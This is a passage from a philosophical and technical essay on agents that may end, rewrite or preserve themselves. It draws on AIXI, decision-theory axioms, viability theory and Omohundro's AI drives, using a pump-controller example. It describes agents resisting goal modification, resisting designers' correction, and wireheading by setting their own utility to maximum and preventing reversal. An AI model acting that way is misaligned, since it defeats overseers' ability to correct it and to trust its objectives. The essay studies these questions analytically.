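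Both results bear on premise 2 of the exclusion argument, which says that the agent's self-model is accurate. An agent that has survived many real dangers will tend to underestimate them, so it may fail to recognise an agency-ending action. An agent that has always kept away from the cliff can have an accurate belief about it, but it does not need to exclude the cliff, because it values death at 0 and walking on at more than 0. If all its rewards were negative, the same belief would give it a reason to choose the cliff.

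### Reading the missing probability as ignorance

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories, including histories that end. The designer can then choose a value for each ending instead of leaving it at zero by default. Suppose the pump controller receives one last reading, which confirms that its power reserve is going into the pumps, and then receives nothing more. The utility function can give that history a value of 100. The last reading is necessary because the function evaluates sequences of completed exchanges, each consisting of an action and the percept that follows it. Without that reading, Sacrifice would get the same value as any other fatal action at the same point.

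The utility function has to be continuous, which roughly means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its value to any desired precision. Wyeth and Hutter show why with an agent that can press a button once, at any time, for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where *t* is the step at which it presses. Waiting one more step always gives a slightly higher reward, and never pressing gives none, so there is no best policy even though the agent assigns a value to every future. This problem has nothing to do with the agent's survival.

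Wyeth and Hutter also question whether missing probability should be read as death. A program that stops producing predictions may just be a poor predictor, and they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. They think it is just as natural to treat it as total ignorance about what comes next. On that reading, the semimeasure represents a family of ordinary probability distributions, one for each way of distributing the missing probability.

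An agent that holds a family of distributions needs a rule for choosing, and Wyeth and Hutter examine the *Choquet integral*, which in this setting is the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the family gives. In the gauge example, suppose a high reading is worth 10 and a low one 4. Assigning all of the missing 0.1 to "high" gives an expected utility of 8.2, and assigning it all to "low" gives 7.6, so the Choquet integral is 7.6. Treating the missing 0.1 as death, with a utility of zero, gives 7.2, while rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gives 8.

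If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the ignorance reading gives the same values as the original AIXI formula. The worst thing that could follow a break in the predictions is then an endless run of zero rewards, which has the same value as death. The agent would therefore make the same choices whether it expected to die or expected the worst possible rewards.

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows how the two readings differ. At each step the agent can take action 1, which safely gives a reward of 1, or action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at step *t* are weighted by 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 collects its reward at step *t* only if it survives *t* even chances of ending, so that policy is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64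 + …) = 2/3. If the end of the interaction means death, the agent should take action 1. But if action 2 gave a reward of 4 instead of 2, always taking it would be worth 4/3, and the agent would accept an even chance of death at every step. If death has any finite value, a large enough reward would make the agent accept such a risk, and only an infinite penalty would prevent this.

On the ignorance reading, the agent prefers action 2 even at the original price. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the worst that can follow a break is a reward of 1 at every step. Always taking action 2 therefore earns at least 1 at every step, plus an extra 1 at each step reached without a break, which comes to 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. If the break really is death, the agent is making a terrible mistake, because it assumed the worst about everything it thought possible but never considered a future without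 rewards.

The ignorance reading handles the engineer's subtraction better. Suppose the possible rewards originally ran from 0 to 1 and the engineer subtracts 1 from all of them. The worst possible continuation is now −1 at every step, or −10 in total, so the agent prefers to survive at −5. The subtraction no longer changes the agent's choice because it lowers the worst case along with everything else. The reversal in Theorem 8 occurs because the value of death stays fixed at zero while the other rewards change.

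But under the Choquet integral, a history that stops is never worth more than the worst way it could have continued, so the integral cannot represent an agent that would prefer to stop. The death reading can represent such an agent, and Wyeth and Hutter accordingly find that its most general utilities cannot be written as Choquet integrals. Where the Choquet integral applies, it has a computational advantage, since a program can approach the correct value through increasingly accurate underestimates. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance by itself does not justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead.

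### Comparing histories instead of states

Philosophers have similarly debated whether a person could ever rationally choose death. Philip Devine argued in 1978 that no one could. *Stoic Defence of Physician-Assisted Suicide* (Tomasini, 2014) sets out his reasoning. Devine assumes that death is annihilation, so nobody can experience it. He infers that nobody can know what it is, and he holds that a rational choice requires knowing what one is choosing. *In Defence of Deciding to Die* (Carley, 2012) explains what Devine calls the "logical opaqueness" of death. People who try to imagine being dead tend to imagine darkness or sleep, which are experiences of someone who is alive, so they reason about something other than death.

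Devine's argument resembles the missing-standpoint argument, but it concerns knowledge rather than evaluation. The philosopher David Mayo, whose reply Tomasini also reports, denies that nobody can know what death is just because nobody can experience it. If we have good reason to think that death is annihilation, it is hard to say what further fact about it we are missing. Mayo adds that people regularly choose rationally without knowing everything about the alternatives. The pump controller doesn't face the temptation that worries Devine, because it can predict the result of Sacrifice without imagining what stopping would be like.

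Devine's argument relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide calls the "two-state" requirement, that a judgement about choosing death must compare being alive with being dead. Christopher Cowley's more recent version is that the person would have no future to look forward to. Philosophers have widely rejected the requirement, according to the encyclopedia, and the usual alternative comes from Richard Brandt. In 1975 he described the decision as "a choice between future world-courses", in some of which the person dies earlier than in others. The question is which course the person would choose if they made the best use of information and took all their desires into account. Steven Luper likewise compares a shorter life with a longer one.

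Carley points out that the two-state requirement would also undermine decisions to go on living. If a future without the person cannot enter the comparison, someone offered a painful treatment for a fatal illness has nothing to weigh it against and would have to accept it, whatever it involved. The exclusion argument has the same problem. If a controller cannot compare Sacrifice with Continue, then Continue is the only option with a numerical value, but that does not show that it is better.

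In Brandt's world-courses, as in Wyeth and Hutter's histories, an ending is one feature of what the agent evaluates. *Severity and death* applies this idea to well-being through what it calls the life-comparative account. Someone who has had 100 units of well-being by age 40, and would have another 100 by 80, loses 100 units by dying at 40. The calculation doesn't use a level of well-being for the dead, who have none.

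Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us because we and our death are never present together. Skrzypek (2024), in *Epicureanism and euthanasia*, argues that death cannot benefit us for the same reason. He imagines two lives that are identical for seventy years. The first then ends with a total value of 100, while the second continues through two years of suffering and ends with a total of 90. The lives differ only in those two years, when the person in the first life no longer exists, so Skrzypek concludes that the first life is at no time better *for her*.

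Someone who compares whole lives can reply that one life may be better in total than another without being better at any particular moment. But even if Skrzypek is right, his conclusion concerns what is good for the person who dies. He allows that one state of affairs may be better than another without being better for anyone. That is enough for the controller's ranking, because the controller rates Sacrifice highly because of the water.

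His example also depends on where zero lies on the scale for a year of life, a difficulty that he does not discuss and that AIXI shares. If we add 6 points to the value of every year lived, the seventy-year life rises from 100 to 520 and the seventy-two-year life rises from 90 to 522, so the longer life now comes out ahead. Comparing whole lives removes the need to say what being dead is like, but someone still has to decide where zero lies. For human well-being, a plausible zero is a year that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. AIXI's rewards have no such natural zero, so their designer has to supply one.

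Uncertainty also changes the comparison, because death is irreversible. *The Option Value of Life* treats staying alive as keeping an option open, much as an investor might delay selling an asset that cannot be bought back. Suppose an agent's future is equally likely to be worth 10 or −12, and the agent will learn which at the next step, losing nothing by waiting. Committing now to continue has an expected value of −1, which is worse than stopping, worth 0. If the agent waits, it can continue in the good case and stop in the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. An agent that compares complete policies, as AIXI does, accounts for this automatically, because "wait, then decide" is one of the policies it can choose.

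## Excluding an action or giving it a large cost

A defender of exclusion could drop the claim that a future without the agent has no value, and instead have the agent rank its own end below every other outcome and refuse any gamble that risked it. Such an agent can't be an expected utility maximiser, because it breaks one of the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory.

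### The continuity axiom

Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, states the axiom for any three outcomes such that the agent prefers A to B and B to C. There must be some probability *p*, strictly between 0 and 1, that makes the agent indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise:

B ∼ [A, p, C]

Suppose the pump controller prefers both to deliver more water and to keep running. Let A be 61 units delivered with the controller intact, B be 60 units delivered with the controller intact, and C be the controller's permanent end. A controller with an absolute ban prefers B to every gamble between A and C, even when the chance of C is one in a trillion. No value of *p* makes it indifferent between B and the gamble, so its preferences violate continuity.

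*The Archimedean axiom* (2011), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a version of the continuity requirement that has two parts. Some gamble between the best and worst outcomes must be better than the middle one, and another must be worse. The ban breaks only the first part. Continuity applies only to outcomes that the agent has ranked, so it doesn't apply to McFadzean's undefined values. An agent that cannot rank its own end against other outcomes instead breaks the completeness axiom, which requires it to be able to compare any two options.

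Violating continuity may not be irrational. In an example Stefánsson takes from Luce and Raiffa, B is a very good life, A is a marginally better one and C is death. Many people feel that no chance of A could justify any risk of C. The usual reply is that people take such risks all the time, for example when they cross back over a road to pick up a £5 note they dropped, although a car might kill them. But this shows only that people take such risks, and Stefánsson allows that someone who refused to might still be rational.

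He then shows that this refusal is hard to combine with a willingness to take smaller risks. Suppose we rank all outcomes in small steps, with a catastrophe at the bottom. Even people who reject continuity for catastrophes may accept it for neighbouring outcomes, and would risk something slightly worse for a good enough chance of something slightly better. Suppose they also accept that when the bad result of a gamble becomes one step worse, a higher chance of the good result can make up for it. If we keep making the bad result one step worse, it eventually becomes the catastrophe, and they are still willing to gamble at some odds. This holds as long as their indifference is transitive, meaning that if they are indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, they are indifferent between X and Z.

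To stop the slide, an agent has to refuse compensation for the step into catastrophe while accepting it for every earlier step. For the controller, this might be the step from a power reserve just large enough to keep its evaluator working to one slightly too small. An agent that cares about its agency may see that step as different in kind from the others, while one that cares only about water will judge it by the amount of water lost.

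Stefánsson also describes an agent with a less absolute attitude, who faces ten possible outcomes, of which only the worst is catastrophic. The agent would risk the catastrophe to get from the second-worst outcome to the best, but never for a small improvement on an outcome that is already good. So someone who would not risk death for a marginally better life need not reject every such risk. Stefánsson finds the view that no improvement could justify the risk too extreme. Even if that view is permissible, the exclusion argument works only if it is compulsory.

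### Every action carries some risk

An agent can use a ban on outcomes only by turning it into a ban on actions. In the strict version in the notes to *I.1 — Reflective Stability and the Sovereign Kernel*, a change is admissible only if every state it might produce preserves the kernel. No real action could pass that test. Lightning may strike the pump house whether the controller runs the pumps as usual or does nothing. In *Alignment as Semantic Constraint*, McFadzean calls the objection that such an agent would freeze "correct".

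Giving the controller's end a utility of minus infinity doesn't help, because an action with a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing it then has an expected utility of minus infinity too. Continue ties with Sacrifice, so the controller has no reason to prefer Continue, even though Continue will almost certainly leave it running.

*Lexicographic preferences* solve this problem. They work like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* defines them as giving one good absolute priority over another. The controller could score each action with two numbers, the chance of keeping a working evaluator and the expected amount of water delivered, and compare the water only when the chances are equal. It could then rank every action, however risky, without contradiction.

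Gérard Debreu proved that no standard utility function can represent a lexicographic preference over two continuously varying goods. *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*, by Blume and colleagues, traces the idea of a lexicographic utility function in economics to von Neumann and Morgenstern's book.

Under a strict ordering, the controller gives up any amount of water for any gain in safety, however small. Suppose that running the pumps delivers 60 units and leaves the controller a 0.999999999998 chance of keeping its evaluator, while standing idle delivers nothing and raises the chance to 0.999999999999. The controller stands idle to gain one chance in a trillion, and it would do the same if the pumps could deliver 60 million units. The amount of water affects the choice only when two actions are exactly equally safe. Commenters on the LessWrong post *VNM expected utility theory* point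 out that such ties rarely arise, so the lesser goal may as well not exist. McFadzean's earlier formulations used a strict ordering of this kind, but he dropped it because the agent would obsessively reduce risks that were already acceptable ("bunker behavior" in the notes).

With a finite cost, the controller can still do its job. If it sets the cost of its own end at 1,000,000, an action that gains 1 is worth taking when the risk of ending the controller is below one in a million. The cost need not be a special term in the utility function. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that may have to stop once a resource runs out, and describe the implicit trade-offs this creates. A pump controller that values only water has a similar reason to avoid an early end, because it would lose all the water it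 could have delivered later.

McFadzean objects that a large enough reward will outweigh any finite cost. If destruction has a cost of 1,000,000, a gain of 1,000 justifies a one-in-a-thousand risk of it, and a gain of 2,000,000 justifies certain destruction. This is true only if such gains are possible. If the town could never use more than 500,000 units of water, no offer of water would make the controller accept a risk above one half. It would refuse every action that was certain to end its agency, simply by weighing gains against costs.

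### McFadzean's risk threshold

McFadzean's own solution is a tolerance for risk, which he calls ε-admissibility. *I.2 — Agency as Semantic Constraint* gives the formula. The kernel risk of action *a* in state *s* is the probability that the resulting state ω fails the test K:

r_K(a, s) = Pr[K(ω) = 0 | a, s]

An action a in state s is admissible if its risk, r_K(a, s), is no greater than the tolerance ε(s). McFadzean compares ε to the reliability standard for commercial aircraft, which engineers certify without expecting the chance of failure to be zero. Because the designer fixes the tolerance, greater intelligence may make an agent's risk estimates more accurate but does not make the agent more timid.

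The agent compares actions in pairs, using one of two rules. If either action's risk is above ε, it prefers the less risky one. If both risks are at or below ε, it prefers the one that serves its goals better. Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000 and the controller has four options:

| Action | Risk of losing the kernel | Water delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Run gently | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 units |
| Run as usual | 1 in 20,000 | 60 units |
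| Run at high pressure | 1 in 5,000 | 90 units |
| Sacrifice | Certain | 100 units |

The threshold rule selects running as usual. Lexicographic preferences select running gently. A cost of 1,000,000 for losing the kernel also selects running gently, because running as usual would gain 10 units but add 49 units of expected cost. With a cost of 100,000, the controller would run at high pressure, which has the best score in the table (90 − 20 = 70).

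The threshold rule ranks sacrifice last but doesn't exclude any action. If a flood raised every risk above ε, the controller would pick the least risky action. Yet according to the same notes, the agent excludes actions beyond ε from deliberation, and *I.6 — Kernel Formal Properties* gives such actions an undefined value, "Not 'very negative.'" On that version, the flood would leave the controller with no options.

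Risks below the threshold also pose a problem. Running as usual has a 1 in 20,000 chance of ending the controller's agency, and an expected utility calculation needs a value for that branch. If the controller assigns a number, it is evaluating a future without its kernel, which McFadzean said it couldn't do. If it leaves the value undefined, the total is undefined too. The controller could ignore the branch and rescale the other probabilities, but the risk would then have no effect on the calculation, and the controller would take it for one extra drop of water.

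McFadzean's example of an acceptable risk is an agent that drives to the hospital although driving isn't perfectly safe. This looks like trading a little safety for something worth having, but according to the notes, ε is only a tolerance for unavoidable uncertainty and assigns no value to destruction. The agent may not weigh safety against benefits when it drives, but somebody had to set ε at 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10 or 1 in a trillion. It is hard to see how a designer could choose sensibly without considering how bad the loss would be and what the agent could achieve by risking it.

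### How small risks accumulate

A limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. The controller would reject a single action with a risk of 1 in 2,000 but accept the same job in ten steps of 1 in 20,000 each, although the combined risk is practically the same. If it takes a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 at every step, its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent. At one step a minute, 10,000 steps take about a week.

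A shrinking threshold can keep the total small. Suppose the limit at step *t* is 0.01/t², which allows a risk of 1 in 100 at the first step, 1 in 400 at the second and 1 in 900 at the third. The chance of ever losing the kernel cannot exceed the sum of these limits:

0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 0.01 × π²/6 ≈ 0.0164

The controller's chance of survival therefore stays above 98 per cent forever, provided that its risk estimates are right.

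According to the notes, *Structural Alignment I* requires a limit of this kind, which falls towards zero and keeps the total probability of kernel damage bounded. *I.2* instead gives the tolerance a permanent physical floor. The two may apply to different things, because *Structural Alignment I* discusses how the agent revises its interpretation of its goals, while *I.2* covers actions in general. The discrepancy may also come from the note-taker.

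A shrinking threshold may leave the agent unable to act. With the schedule above, the threshold is 1 in a million at step 100 and 1 in ten billion at step 10,000. If lightning and hardware faults give every action a risk of at least 1 in a million, no action is permitted after step 100, which the controller reaches in under two hours at one step a minute.

*Structural Alignment I* suggests making each change smaller instead of stopping. This may work for revisions that an agent can postpone or divide up, but it doesn't reduce background risks such as lightning. If the background risk is a constant 1 in a million per step, no policy can keep the total risk bounded, and the chance of surviving a million steps is at most about 37 per cent. A more sensible budget would count only how much riskier an action is than the safest available alternative. The controller would then always have a permitted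 action, but once the budget became small enough, that might be to do nothing while the water supply ran out.

McFadzean accepts paralysis in a related case. According to the notes on *I.7 — The Interpretation Operator*, if an agent's picture of the world changes so much that its goals no longer refer to anything in it, every action's value becomes undefined and the agent freezes. It can keep learning and may recover. Freezing could be a sensible precaution for an agent considering a rewrite of its own evaluator. It would be much less sensible for an agent in charge of a town's water, because the water would stop even if the agent had assigned no value to that outcome.

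### Viability theory

Jean-Pierre Aubin's *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (1982) introduced non-specialists to a branch of mathematics about keeping a changing system within limits. The theory's central concept is the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system within those limits. A system can be within its limits now but outside its viability kernel if every available course of action will eventually take it past those limits. The viability kernel is different from McFadzean's Sovereign Kernel.

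*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) gives the example of a lake beside a farm, with limits that protect the lake from nutrient overload and the farm from becoming unsustainable. From some states within those limits, even the most severe control cannot keep both the lake and the farm acceptable.

Suppose the pump controller's battery holds at most 10 units and the controller shuts down for good at 0. An hour of pumping or standing idle uses 1 unit. An hour of recharging adds 2 units, but recharging can start only if the battery holds at least 4. The limit requires the battery to hold at least 1 unit at all times.

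We can find the viability kernel by repeatedly removing states from which failure is unavoidable. A battery at 1 will be at 0 in an hour whatever the controller does, so we remove 1. A battery at 2 can only fall to 1, so we remove 2, and then 3 for the same reason. A battery at 4 can recharge to 6, so the process stops and the kernel is every level from 4 to 10. The controller can pump or recharge at 5 or above, but at 4 it must recharge. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) describes a similar procedure, in which calculations over longer and longer periods approach the kernel from above.

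*Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) defines a version of the kernel for uncertain systems. At confidence level β, the kernel contains the states from which some strategy keeps the system within its limits with probability at least β. This probability covers the whole period, so an agent cannot evade the requirement by dividing a dangerous job into small steps. If β is 1 and every scenario has positive probability, the strategy must succeed in all of them. A single scenario with an unavoidable lightning strike then makes the kernel empty, which is the small-risk problem again.

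An agent can therefore use viability theory to work out which actions would preserve its agency, but the theory gives the agent no reason to want to preserve it. An engineer supplies the limits. *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders* (2020) calls the states and controls within them the "so-called desirable set", and the calculation works the same way for any set. For example, if the limit were that the battery must never hold more than 6 units, the kernel would include a flat battery and the controller would have to avoid recharging at 5 or 6.

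*Structural Alignment I* goes further and derives a duty from viability: an agent must not irreversibly collapse the options of future sovereign agents, except to prevent the loss of all those options. According to its notes, this rule follows from viability conditions and is not an ethical prescription. But the conditions can establish only that certain actions would collapse the options. An agent that values only water has a reason to keep those options open if doing so will produce more water, and in the Sacrifice case it won't.

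### Agents that estimate risk badly

Engineers may still have a good reason to impose hard limits, because the weighing relies on the agent's estimates, which can be wrong. Suppose an action would gain the controller 1 unit but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending it, which would lose 1,000,000 units. The expected loss is 100 units, so the controller should refuse. If it estimates the risk at 1 in 100 million, it calculates an expected loss of 0.01 units and goes ahead. Errors this large are plausible for rare events, and having survived earlier dangers can make them worse, as it does for AIXI.

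In Pascal's mugging, a stranger exploits a similar weakness by offering a reward so large that even a tiny probability of receiving it seems to justify paying. *Structural Alignment I* lists such offers among the problems that restricting the agent's options would solve. A controller with a fixed ban on replacing its evaluator would refuse to replace it, however large the reward.

This defence supports some limits better than others. A risk threshold uses the same faulty estimates as the expected utility calculation, so the controller that mistakes a risk of 1 in 10,000 for 1 in 100 million will also wrongly allow the action under a threshold of 1 in a million. A ban on a recognisable kind of action, such as writing to the evaluator's memory, doesn't require the controller to estimate a probability. But the ban will also block some useful repairs and miss dangers that nobody listed.

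Whether the ban is worth having depends on how often the controller would choose Sacrifice by mistake without it. Suppose a well-judged Sacrifice gains 40 units over Continue, while a mistaken one loses 10,000 units of future water. An engineer who cares about water should ban Sacrifice if more than about one in 250 of the controller's choices to sacrifice would be mistaken. This is an ordinary expected utility calculation that includes the value of futures in which the controller no longer exists. A controller that knew its own error rate could do the same calculation and ask for the ban itself. If only one in 10,000 of those choices would be mistaken, it should keep Sacrifice available.

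## Whether an agent would rewrite or give up its own reasoning

The pump controller has reason to refuse Rewrite even without a ban, because it would deliver less water with the evaluator that Rewrite installs. Most goals give an agent a similar reason to protect its judgement, as the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He expected almost all economically rational systems to protect their utility functions from modification and to avoid harm to themselves. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a designer can remove them.

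An agent judges a change to its goal by the goal it has now, which is why Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's site, describes a chess robot that resists becoming interested in checkers because it would then play less chess. An agent's current goal also gives it a reason to survive, since a water controller that has stopped usually delivers no more water.

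This reason comes from the goal, so it disappears when the agent is no longer needed to achieve the goal. A controller that protected itself for the sake of the water then has the same motive for choosing Sacrifice.

Other considerations can also outweigh an agent's reason to keep its goals. According to Self-Aware Systems, a system that has become very poor might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep some of its original goals than be destroyed. Suppose the town's engineers will scrap the controller after 10 more units of water if it refuses to care about electricity bills as well, but it will deliver 40 if it agrees. Agreeing serves its present goal better. A controller that ruled out every change to its goal would refuse, and the town would get 30 fewer units.

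### Three kinds of value function

Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that whether an agent protects its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ makes later steps count for less.

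Let *u* be the agent's present utility function and π the policy it is assessing. Let *u′* and π′ be the utility function and policy that will be in place after the action, and *h′* the history once the action and the next percept have occurred. The three value functions are:

- Hedonistic: Q = E[u′(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Realistic: Q = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π′)]

E is the expected value, and V is the value of everything that follows, which the agent calculates by the same rule. The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function throughout but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function but predicts its future actions from the policy it will actually have.

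For example, suppose the controller delivers 0.6 of the possible water at every step, with γ = 0.9. If it installs an evaluator that always returns 1, it still delivers 0.6 at the current step but only 0.05 at each later step.

| Agent | Value of making no change | Value of installing the constant evaluator | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
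| Realistic | 6 | 1.05 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, always installing the constant evaluator is an optimal policy, because it earns the highest possible utility at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ). In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1. It then has no reason to play well, and only needs to stop anyone from reversing the change. An equivalent result holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its future policy, so better foresight wouldn't prevent this.

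The second theorem shows that the ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent, so it is indifferent to damaging itself. An accurate self-model is not enough to protect an agent from Rewrite, because the agent's value function may ignore what the model predicts about self-modification.

The third theorem states that every policy the realistic agent adopts will choose as well as its original policy would have, judged by its original utility function. Suppose the agent considered installing a policy that would choose badly after some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so this flaw lowers the expected value of installing the policy, and keeping the original one scores higher. The same argument applies at every future step. Hibbard had already shown in 2012 that some optimal policy never modifies the agent, but the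 ignorant agent also has such a policy, along with other optimal policies that ruin it.

### What the third theorem assumes

Everitt and colleagues describe the realistic agent's optimal policies as "essentially non-modifying". The word "essentially" matters because the theorem guarantees that the agent will keep performing well, but guarantees that it will keep its evaluator only where performance depends on it. If a fixed timetable would run the pumps exactly as well as the controller's own deliberation, the realistic controller may install the timetable and discard its evaluator. Doing so would end its agency, and McFadzean includes fixing a single policy in this way among the changes that destroy the kernel. The theorem also covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so the timetable could be useless for operating a valve that the controller never opens.

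Even this limited result assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy, knows the effect of every modification, and cannot be modified by anyone else. It also assumes that percepts keep arriving forever, so the model cannot represent Sacrifice. The AIXI model of death includes Sacrifice but leaves out Rewrite.

The most restrictive assumption is modification independence, under which neither percepts nor utilities depend on how the agent modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues regard this assumption as mainly technical as it applies to the agent's beliefs. But it excludes the cases in which Omohundro expected agents to give up their goals, because nobody can pay an agent to change its goal, or threaten it for refusing, if the world responds the same way in either case.

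Even when all the assumptions hold, the realistic agent may rewrite parts of its reasoning that its designers wanted it to keep. If it is supposed to revise its utility function as it learns, its present function gives it a reason to become an agent that no longer learns. It may stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility. It will also resist designers who want to correct a badly specified goal.

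### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. On its account, an agent is instrumentally irrational when it has a goal and fails to take the means to it. An agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal when it fails to take the means to it, so it is not instrumentally irrational at any time.

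One critic, in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, tests this on a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and must keep it to finish the wall. Replying to a similar objection, a co-author says an agent can use its present goal to look ahead and still regard a failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have the goal when it fails.

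The disagreement is mostly about what a goal is. Another participant distinguishes an agent that scores every future state by its current values from one that scores each state by the values it will have at the time. The first agent has a reason to press the button, while the second, the participant points out, would want to switch immediately to goals that are very easy to achieve. The paper's author accepts neither description and defines a goal more loosely, as an end that the agent intends to bring about.

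An agent with an ordinary utility function belongs to the first type, because it has already ranked the future with a blue wall above the one with an unfinished wall. The timing argument therefore works only for agents whose goals do not rank whole futures. Whether or not it is right, it doesn't help the exclusion argument. If the timing argument is right, Marian can give up her goal without being irrational, and if her critic is right, she has chosen poorly by her own standards but has not contradicted herself.

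### Programs that their environment can overwrite

Everitt and colleagues allow only the agent to change itself. Orseau and Ring proposed a model without that protection, which they call space-time embedded intelligence. As Fallenstein and Soares present it, the agent at time *t* is simply a program, π_t, and the environment determines how likely each program is to be there at the next step:

ρ(π_{t+1} | π_1, …, π_t)

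A utility function scores the sequence of programs so far. Of the programs short enough to run on the original machine, the best initial one has the highest expected discounted total score. The environment may preserve the program, alter it or replace it with nonsense. A program that rewrites itself is one more physical process that affects which program comes next, so self-modification needs no special treatment.

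Suppose two programs can run the pumps. The fast one earns 0.6 at each step, but after every step there is a 0.1 chance that heat from the pumps will overwrite it with code that earns nothing from then on. The slow one earns 0.5 at each step and produces too little heat to be overwritten. With γ = 0.9, the fast program is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 3.2, and the slow one is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. If better cooling reduces the chance of overwriting to 0.01, the fast program is worth about 5.5 and becomes the better choice.

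Both calculations for the fast program include futures with no working evaluator, which contribute zero. So making the agent a physical part of its world, as the exclusion argument requires, doesn't create a gap in the values. The utility function here belongs to an engineer outside the machine, and a defender of the argument might object to that, but Fallenstein and Soares point out that a self-improving agent faces the same problem when it decides what its next version should be. Unlike AIXI, which assumes that its later versions will maximise expected utility, an embedded agent has to convince itself of this, and Löb's theorem makes that difficult if it requires a proof.

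### Goals that endorse their own continuation

A realistic agent that values water will keep valuing water, and one that values low electricity bills will keep valuing those. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky uses the title phrase for any property that can take several forms, where an agent with any one form would, other things being equal, choose to become only designs that share that form. Gandhi's goals and those of an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible both meet this condition, although they are very different.

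Yudkowsky distinguishes faults that a self-improving system would tend to correct from properties it would keep. A system that has trouble with general relativity will probably overcome it as its understanding of the world improves. But a system that wants paperclips would keep wanting them and use its better understanding to make more. Yudkowsky thinks prior probabilities and some decision theories would persist in the same way, so a system vulnerable to Pascal's mugging might remain vulnerable however capable it became.

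This is a serious problem for an argument meant to protect agency whatever the agent wants. One controller might value only water, while another might rank the loss of its evaluator below every other outcome. Each would normally build successors like itself, but the first would choose Sacrifice and the second would not. So McFadzean can show that his design would approve of itself on reflection, but this doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt it.

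Reflection rules out some designs. A hedonistic controller that starts with the goal of getting water will replace that goal with a constant as soon as it can. But reflection doesn't select among the many goals that remain.

### Rational irrationality

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, describes a case in which a man does best by impairing his own judgement. A robber threatens to start killing the man's children unless the man opens his safe. Even if the man gives in, the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man has a drug that would briefly make him very irrational. If he takes it, threats become pointless and he can't call the police, so the robber is less likely to kill anyone. Parfit concludes that taking the drug is rational.

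The drug is more like Rewrite than Sacrifice, because the man keeps acting, but in self-defeating ways. For instance, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. An agent that ruled out every action of this kind couldn't take the drug and would have to face the robber while still rational. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't forbid taking the drug, because it assumes modification independence, and that assumption fails when the robber responds to the change in the man's mind.

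In their long dispute, Parfit and David Gauthier agreed that the man should take the drug but disagreed about whether his actions under its influence are rational. Gauthier held that an action is rational if it results from a disposition that is good for the agent to have, so he considered the man's crazy behaviour rational. He also pointed out that the behaviour helps to convince the robber. Parfit therefore changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts then achieves nothing, but Gauthier's view still implies that it is rational, which Parfit found hard to believe.

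Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, bases his reasons on promises and explains them with an example of two farmers. One needs help with his harvest next week, and his neighbour will need help a week later. The neighbour will help only if the first farmer sincerely assures him of help in return. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by returning the favour. If he thinks that rationality would then require him to break his word, he can't sincerely give it, and both men harvest alone.

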